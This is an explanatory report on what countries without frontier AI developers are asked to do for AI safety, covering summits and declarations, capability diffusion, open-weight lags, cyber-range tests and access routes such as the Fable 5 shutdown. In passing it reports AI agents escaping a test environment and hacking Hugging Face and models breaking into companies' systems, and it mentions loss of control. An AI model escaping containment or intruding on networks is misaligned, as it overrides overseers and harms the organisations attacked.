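# Global access to frontier AI and the safety responsibilities of countries that do not build it

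## Which countries are outside the AI frontier, and what are they asked to do?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, but people use them in almost every country, and the harm they can do can cross borders. Many proposals for keeping these systems safe therefore need help from governments that have no such company at home. Diplomats now discuss what those governments should do and what they would get in return. Representatives of 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, compared with close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, gave those counts to the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*.

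In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments defined "frontier AI" as any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as paraphrased in Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. Taken literally, that definition now covers many models, including some from Paris, Toronto and Abu Dhabi. A relative definition, in which the frontier moves as the best systems improve, is more useful. A frontier country is then one that hosts developers at the frontier, at present mainly the United States and China, and every other country is non-frontier.

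The boundary of the AI frontier is slightly blurred, because Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Sakana AI in Japan all build serious models. The United Arab Emirates also has its own model family, Falcon, with a recent version for the Emirati dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). But none of these developers leads the field, and their governments face roughly the same choices as others that depend on foreign systems.

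### Unlike countries under one label

The term "non-frontier" defines countries by what they lack, but these countries differ in what they have, so a request that is easy for one government can be meaningless for another.

Some of these countries supply AI hardware or what is needed to make it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Japanese firms provide much of the other chipmaking equipment and many of the chemicals. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of the leading processors, is also in this group, although it has no seat at the UN. These governments can slow a foreign developer by refusing an export licence.

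Developers want to sell to the hundreds of millions of people in the European Union, India and Brazil, which gives regulators there some influence over companies they cannot otherwise reach. The Gulf states and Malaysia host large data centres, often full of chips that belong to foreign companies, so they have physical control over machines they did not design.

Other countries have none of these things. Barbados is fairly prosperous but has fewer than 300,000 people, and Rwanda is poor, with some fourteen million. Both mostly import AI on terms that others set. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often get no chance to bring their perspective to rules that affect them, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

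The groups overlap. The Netherlands is a chip-supply state inside a large market, and the United Arab Emirates both hosts data centres and trains models. People in this debate also use the term "middle powers" for non-frontier countries with enough market size, industry or diplomatic weight to influence others. Most countries in the first three groups qualify. Barbados would not qualify by size, though it hosted a UN summit on AI safety in November 2026.

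### Five kinds of responsibility

The requests are scattered across declarations, speeches and campaign letters. They fall into five kinds and vary a good deal in how much they require.

The most demanding request is that a country neither develop dangerous systems nor let anyone else develop them on its soil. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits that would apply to every advanced developer, with robust enforcement. In practice, such limits would first bind the United States and China, where the developers are, and then countries with enough electricity, capital and data-centre space for a large project to move there, such as the Gulf states. Rwanda would give up nothing today by making this promise, but doing so might later stop developers from moving there to avoid limits elsewhere.

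A second request is to police chips and data centres, which means knowing who holds large numbers of advanced chips and refusing shipments or services to the wrong customers. The closest thing to a working example is Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical raw materials and to protect sensitive technologies. It had fourteen members, including Norway, Japan, South Korea, India and Qatar, when the Norwegian government published *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Its stated purposes are economic and strategic, so it is not a safety agreement, but a government would need much the same tools to enforce limits on dangerous training. This responsibility falls almost entirely on chip-supply states and data-centre hosts, because countries such as Barbados have little to police.

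Many more countries can test and regulate imported systems. Norway, which is outside the EU but inside its single market, is adopting the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Its government planned a national version to take effect from late summer 2026, along with a new body called KI-Norge, according to the Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*. Singapore has gone further on the technical side, with an AI Safety Institute that helps develop evaluation tools and shared good practice, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. In principle, every country that imports AI has this duty, but in practice it falls on those with a working regulator and a market that developers don't want to lose. The rest can copy rules or rely on tests that others have run.

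Countries are asked to be able to withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks and system failures, whoever caused them. This request makes sense even if every attempt to influence developers fails. The standard example of such defence is a national incident response team, the specialists a bank or ministry calls when somebody has broken into its network. Before the Barbados summit, Gill noted that low-income countries have only a handful of these teams between them, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Defence is the one responsibility that applies to poor importers as much as to anyone else, because attackers also target countries that have no AI industry.

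Last, governments want one another to report serious incidents and to join common institutions. Costa Rica proposed a modest start at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to the UN transcript. Before the next such meeting, in 2027, countries would work on a shared vocabulary, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods that work in several languages, and would begin working towards recognising each other's tests. Any country can join such a scheme, but the most valuable reports have to come from the developers and the governments that host them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres seemed to accept this when he told the General Assembly in September that the countries leading the technology must share information on emerging safety risks and cooperate on testing, as Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reported.

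Countries outside the AI frontier do not all have the same safety burdens. South Korea and Qatar could do a great deal about hardware, and the EU about market rules, while Rwanda could mainly improve its own defences.

### Three kinds of reason

The access argument is that a country should adopt safety measures because it will get better access to AI in return. There is clearly demand for access. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration that took note of a voluntary charter for spreading basic AI resources, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*.

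The catch-up argument is that a country should support safety measures because they will narrow the gap between it and the leaders. It appeals to an ambition visible in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). That piece promoted a plan by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for mid-sized economies to build advanced AI together, and warned that those unable to build models or obtain the hardware must choose between dependence and weakness.

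Countries can also support AI safeguards out of self-interest, without either promise. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained the signing of an international appeal in September 2026 by saying that the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore require cooperation. He gave this reason on Facebook, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Gill told Goldberg that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

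These reasons differ in how much they depend on what the leading countries do later. A government that strengthens its hospitals' networks for its own sake benefits whatever the United States or China does next, while one that signs an agreement in the hope of gaining access or catching up is relying on how those two countries behave afterwards.

### The diplomacy, from Bletchley to Bridgetown

Governments have so far made their requests in declarations and appeals, none of which is legally binding. Since 2023, both frontier countries have disappeared from the list of signatories, while many non-frontier countries remain on it.

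All 28 governments at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. Computer Weekly's list of signatories includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, but not Barbados or Malaysia. The signatories agreed to identify shared AI risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop risk-based national policies, including tools for safety testing, though each country could choose its own approach. More than 100 civil society organisations called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that large technology companies dominated a closed event.

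Guterres launched the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025 with a speech that promised every country a seat (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). Its goals were safe and trustworthy systems, rules that work across borders, and open innovation. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), a page from UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre. Guterres set out four priorities there, which IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, listed as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. These were non-binding requests, because the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion of AI.

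The incidents that made the autumn's diplomacy urgent also came that July. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests.

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The full text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

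1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

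Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. They represented every type of non-frontier country: the Netherlands among the chip suppliers, Germany and Spain among the large markets, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain from the Gulf, and Kenya and Moldova among the poorer importers. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, along with the United States and China. South Korea and Brazil did not sign either. By the eve of the Barbados summit in late November, the signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics.

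The appeal's weak point is its first request, mandatory testing, because most of the companies it would apply to are in two countries whose leaders did not sign. The appeal also creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no compulsory testing regime, as the Hindustan Times (2026) observed. These would all need further negotiation.

French President Emmanuel Macron took a different route and brought the companies in. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 9 November 2026) cites the Finnish and Norwegian appeal as one of its foundations. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it that day, and all of them except France had already signed the September appeal. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not, although US Treasury Secretary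 Scott Bessent took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The guest list in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) suggests that leaders from Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone also attended, but their countries were not among the first six signatories.

The Paris commitments are more detailed than the September ones and divide the work by role. According to ABC Color, developers promised to disclose what their systems can do and where they are dangerous, to let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Everyone agreed to work on a common evaluation framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems,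 and to publish the non-sensitive results in a public repository.

However, the declaration sets no deadlines or shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA told reporters that it lacked teeth. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Still, unlike the September appeal, the declaration contains promises from some American developers, even though their government declined to sign it.

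Shortly before the Barbados summit, Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers supporting the Paris Call. According to dpa-AFX, a financial news agency, Macron said on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it, and argued that accepting its principles should be a condition of market access.

Speaking by video to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted together, Guterres called for UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying it. Guterres has proposed a capacity-building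 fund to provide that support. In his opening speech, which WAM (2026) summarised, he spoke of comparable assessments and common terms rather than identical rules everywhere, with each country better able to test AI in its own setting.

Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The hosts instead issued an appeal, so there is no list of signatories to compare with those of September and early November. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called it a political appeal without firm financial pledges and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend.

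## Why would a country that builds no frontier AI need safety measures?

The Bridgetown appeal came without firm financial pledges, so a finance minister could reasonably ask why a country should adopt safety measures when it may get nothing in return. One reason is self-interest, because AI also harms countries that build none of the leading systems.

Attackers can work from anywhere. In late 2026, AI-assisted cyberattacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. None of these targets is in a country that builds frontier AI. Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

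Imported systems can also fail without an attack, in languages and institutions where their developers never tested them. A dangerous capability that one company has today will probably reach many other people later, including criminals. A country faces these risks whether or not it signed anything in September or November.

### How a capability spreads

Training a model to any fixed standard gets cheaper over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

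Two trends explain the fall. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. Meanwhile, researchers found algorithms that need less computing for the same result. In image recognition, the requirement halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends in one formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts that money into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into the model's performance, p. Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys better performance each year.

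At those two rates, chips cut the cost of a fixed level of performance twofold in two years and algorithms cut it a little over sixfold, for a combined fall of about thirteenfold. A training run that cost $100 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, would cost about $8 million after two years and $600,000 after four. The estimate is close to the tenfold fall that Mosaic claimed for GPT-3, though language models may not follow the image-recognition rate exactly.

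Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, for the richest developers as well as everyone else.

They illustrate this with an imaginary Capability X and three actors: a developer that spends heavily, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first nobody can build a model with Capability X. One round of efficiency gains allows the developer to build one, a second allows the company to, and a third allows the individual to. By then the developer is well past Capability X and may have found something more dangerous. A non-frontier country therefore faces each new danger first from a few foreign companies that it can't supervise, and later from too many actors for anyone to supervise.

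This simple version assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. The leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens their lead. But actors who can download or steal a model don't need to train it themselves. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, the capability spreads immediately and permanently.

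### How far behind the downloadable models are

For most criminals, then, the delay that matters is the time until an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can do what the best closed models do now. The latest measurement is from October 2026, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, by Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI. It found that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

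The lag seems shorter for general ability. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the equivalent figure in October 2025 as three months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a similar result for hacking ability in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the earlier GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier on short tasks and up to seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the open-weight model most capable at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

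These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks covering various abilities, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the private figure is probably more accurate for general ability. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

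The lag appears to be between four and ten months, and the best guess for cyberattacks is about six. The trend is unclear because AISI's estimate shrank while Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly.

Criminals who wait for an open-weight model also get one with fewer restrictions. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do these things, and users can remove any remaining safeguards. Open models can be very cheap too. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

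There is some evidence that criminals will take the opportunity. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals preparing a mass hacking campaign. Google had high confidence that AI had helped develop the tool the criminals planned to use.

### How long a country has to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this lag an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

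Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous training runs. But to keep one fixed capability, such as help with hacking a power grid, away from everyone dangerous, it would have to watch more people each year as the cost of developing that capability falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, and they would still miss some. She concludes that permanent prevention would be oppressive and ineffective, and that governments should use the time before the capability spreads to strengthen their defences.

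Many of her suggestions involve no AI. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery after a large attack, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations against harm from AI by the point at which they interrupt it. For an attack on an electricity grid, "avoidance" makes an attempt less likely, for example through agreements that help police pursue attackers abroad. "Defence" makes an attempt less likely to succeed, through better security tools and shared warnings. "Remedy" limits the damage once the power is off, through backup equipment, rapid repair plans and compensation. Bernardi and colleagues liken this to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions. The framework suits small importing countries because it takes the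 spread of AI as given and covers what they can still do.

The buffer helps a country more if it can prepare quickly. If a dangerous capability takes L months to get from the frontier to a freely available model, and a country that starts preparing at once needs T months, the country is exposed for T − L months, or not at all if T is smaller than L. The table shows the months of exposure for three invented preparation times and three lags within the measured range.

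| Preparation time (T) | Lag (L) of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 24 months | 20 | 17 | 14 |

A well-run bank might be in the top row, and a health ministry that must replace old computers through public tenders might be in the bottom row. The dispute over the exact lag matters a good deal to a country that needs a year, but a country that needs two years has a long period of exposure under any of the estimates.

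Under the formula, early warning also shortens a country's exposure. Seeing the capability coming six months ahead cuts exposure by six months, and starting six months late adds six. Toner therefore recommends lengthening the buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents, which raises L, and by forecasting better. Forecasters could use, for instance, the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons.

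But there is no buffer against some attackers. Anyone who steals a closed model or gets around its safeguards has the capability immediately. So does a frontier system that breaks into other people's networks by itself, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems did in the incidents disclosed in July 2026.

Recent forecasts have also been inaccurate. AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget.

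Two OpenAI models had done so by 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both succeeded in every completed run, although the network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

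The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. So the test is weak evidence about whether an attack on a particular hospital or ministry would succeed. It is better evidence about how fast models are improving, because an older model from the same company could not solve the range at all.

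Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Help Net Security reported that he expected open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027. A six-month lag would put their arrival at about June 2027. A country that began a two-year programme in December 2026 would finish in December 2028, after 18 months of exposure.

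By then the country would also be behind on newer threats. The April and December results were eight months apart. If jumps of that size continue at that rate, two or three more will come before a two-year programme is complete, so a slow-moving state cannot keep up by preparing for one capability at a time. It needs general measures that work against almost any attacker.

Haigh gave this kind of advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists his recommendations, which include disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, fixing known flaws within hours, retiring equipment that nobody can maintain and keeping tested backups. He said that only the urgency was new. Epoch AI's findings suggest why flaws need to be fixed so quickly. In October 2026, its researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes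 for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

Adaptation has limits even for a country that does all this. Toner is much less confident that it would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that some technologies favour the attacker however well equipped the defender is. For example, even a very good AI system for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse system.

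People also disagree about whether a longer lag helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes him alongside an opponent, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both arguments apply to countries outside the frontier. AISI says the buffer helps defenders who have the best closed systems, but a ministry without those systems may depend on the same open models as its attackers.

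### Which measures pay off at home

In the worked example, cutting the country's preparation time (T) by a month helps it exactly as much as lengthening the lag (L) by a month. But a government can shorten its preparation time on its own, and it keeps most of the benefit. A longer lag depends mainly on developers abroad and protects every country, including those that did nothing to lengthen it.

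The same difference appears throughout the list of requests. If Kenya patches its tax authority's computers, Kenyans get most of the benefit, though neighbours whom hackers might otherwise have attacked through those machines also benefit a little. If Kenya tests a medical chatbot in Swahili before clinics buy it, Kenyan patients are safer. Either measure is worth taking if it benefits Kenya more than it costs.

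A country can lose by refusing to host dangerous training, however, even when the world gains. Suppose that a data-centre project is worth $1 billion to the host country, and that refusing it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm around the world. If the host would suffer 1% of that harm, refusing saves it $100 million but costs it $1 billion. The host would be $900 million worse off, although the world as a whole would be $9 billion better off. Other possible hosts face the same incentives, so each would prefer to leave the refusing to others, which economists call free riding.

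The numbers are invented, and two things could change the result. A large market such as the EU would suffer a bigger share of any worldwide harm, so it has more reason to act alone than a small Gulf state with plenty of electricity. A government that thinks an uncontrolled AI system could destroy its own country would also estimate its expected loss at far more than 1% of $10 billion. If its estimate were above $1 billion, refusing would be worthwhile even without other countries' help.

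However, refusing to host a project helps a country only if the project stops. If the developer moves to a neighboring country, the first country faces the same danger and gets none of the investment. Bernardi and colleagues expect some permissive countries to remain even if others require safeguards. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that pauses in development work best while only a few actors have the dangerous capability. As costs fall, more actors can continue while others pause, so a long pause may need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing.

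A government that reports a break-in suffers embarrassment, while other countries learn from the incident. But a group of governments can share its incident reports only with members that contribute their own, which gives each government a selfish reason to take part. No group can limit the benefit of not building a dangerous system to its members, because every country becomes safer.

Self-interest therefore strongly supports domestic defence and local testing. It supports hosting limits only if a country expects others to adopt them too, or if somebody compensates it for its losses.

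### Risks in the model and risks in its use

A government that accepts all this could still object that the listed dangers mostly threaten other people. Liz Orembo makes that case in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She works at Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. She wrote after the UN's Geneva meeting in July, where the safety session focused on making national frameworks compatible and spent little time on what counts as safe.

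Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and whether people can challenge the result. Her examples are credit scores that shut informal workers out of borrowing, digital identity schemes that citizens can't refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no appeal. She accepts that model risks are legitimate and serious, but objects that most international effort goes into measuring them while more ordinary systems already threaten people's livelihoods.

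She also explains why a safety test done in London may not be enough for Nairobi. Safety rules often assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity and a press that exposes failures. A published report about a system's faults can lead to a lawsuit or a ban where these exist, but may change nothing where they don't. An unaltered model can therefore pass every frontier safety test and still be unsafe in a country that lacks them.

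The clearest examples involve language. According to Orembo, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that machines had translated antibiotics as insecticides and confused categories of disease. Digital Trends, summarising a report by the news site Rest of World, describes what is probably the same research. It says that machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It adds that models can invent facts more often in languages with little training data, and that safeguards which catch harmful requests in English may miss them or be easier to bypass in those languages.

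The mistranslations show that serious errors occur, but neither account reports how often, or whether any patient was harmed. It is also unclear how far the newest models share these faults. Still, a health ministry would have reason to want such a tool checked before nurses rely on it, even without a precise error rate. The lack of figures partly supports Orembo's point, because countries that can't test imported systems have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, and few people elsewhere study how these systems handle Tigrinya.

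Her objection is strongest as a complaint about priorities. It does not show that African countries can ignore model risks, since a criminal with a capable open-weight model can attack a hospital in Addis Ababa as easily as one in Manchester, and perhaps more easily if its computers are older. And several measures deal with both kinds of risk:

- **Testing in local languages** can find mistranslations and also weak safeguards. A safeguard that fails in Tigrinya is a problem for everybody, because an attacker anywhere could put a request into Tigrinya.
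- **Backup procedures** let a clinic keep working without its software, whether the cause is ransomware or a faulty update.
- **Incident reporting** can cover a wrongly refused welfare payment as well as a break-in, if the forms have room for both. Civil society groups often hear of the payment first, as Orembo points out.
- **Buying rules** can require a supplier to show test results for the languages and conditions in which a ministry will use the system.

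Other measures help with only one of the two concerns. An appeals process for credit decisions can help a trader whose loan application a computer rejected, but it does nothing against a cyberattack. A laboratory test of whether a model helps with biological weapons does nothing for that trader. Work on the two concerns then requires the same engineers, since those who could run advanced model tests are often the ones who could audit a welfare system or secure a ministry's network, and poor countries have very few of them.

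A small country should probably leave most tests of dangerous capabilities to bodies such as Britain's AISI. A model's ability to help build a weapon doesn't depend much on where the user is, so a Kenyan team that repeated the British test would learn little. Local staff do more good by working on ordinary network security and by testing what does vary by place, such as whether the model understands a nurse in Mombasa, which AISI is unlikely to find out.

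This division of labour makes importing countries rely on foreign testers. As Orembo notes, the institutes' access to frontier models depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies that build them, so an importing country would be trusting evidence that a developer could stop supplying. She wants African institutions to be able to evaluate imported frontier systems themselves. Since 54 countries can't each build a sophisticated testing body, she proposes a regional institute under the African Union that would pool scarce experts. It could run local-language tests for many governments at once and keep a few staff who can check the foreign results.

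## How do these countries get access to AI, and who can withdraw it?

An African testing institute could evaluate a frontier system only if someone gave it access, and a hospital or tax authority would also need someone to give it access. Countries that build no frontier AI have four main routes to it: paid use over the internet, selective programmes, open-weight models and imported chips. The routes differ in what the user still has if the supplier stops providing access.

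### Four routes

Most people outside the frontier countries pay to use a model over the internet. They send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's computers and get answers back. Anthropic sells its Claude models through its own website and apps and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A bank in Nairobi can start building a product on such a model the day it signs up, but it does not get a copy of the model. The developer can close the account, retire the model or change the price, and the developer's government can order it to cut off access.

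Paying customers don't get everything a model can do. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public version, Fable 5, had filters that blocked many requests about computer security, including harmless ones. The other, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of Fable customers' data so that it could investigate misuse. This retention could be awkward for a foreign ministry with confidential files.

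The trusted partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its strongest models to find and fix software flaws. It had about 200 members by June, according to the technology news site Techzine. Members get hacking ability that nobody can buy, but Anthropic decides who joins, and Techzine reported that its exact criteria were unknown.

Users of open-weight models can run them without a connection, retrain them on their own language and keep them permanently. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) treats the developer's loss of control as a danger, but it is the main attraction for an importing country. No one can recall a downloaded copy, though developers can stop publishing new models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release weights in tiers, according to demonstrated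 safety, and withhold models when there are credible threats of misuse. Under such a system, a country could keep a model it downloaded in 2026 but never receive the 2027 version.

Large open models also need a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, plus more memory for its working data. A ministry can rent the machines, but then their owner can end the contract.

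Countries with enough money can import chips to run open models of their choice or train smaller ones, but few countries have many chips. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems, as reported in The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). The United States can refuse to license future chip shipments, and since November 2026 it has also claimed a say in how foreign data centres use some of the chips they already have.

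### The Mythos and Fable episode

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public, because it thought the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic gave access to twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to 40 organisations it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

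European governments were mostly left out. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model, but Britain's AISI had tested it and published an assessment.

The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to technical capacity. AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to fill important posts. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, gave a legal reason instead: Anthropic had not put the model on the European market, so the Act's binding obligations did not apply. If she is right, a large market gives regulators little power over models that developers keep off the market, which may be the most dangerous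 ones.

Access then widened for a while. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that Australia's national security agencies and critical infrastructure defenders received Mythos Preview around the end of May. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both new models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It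 couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

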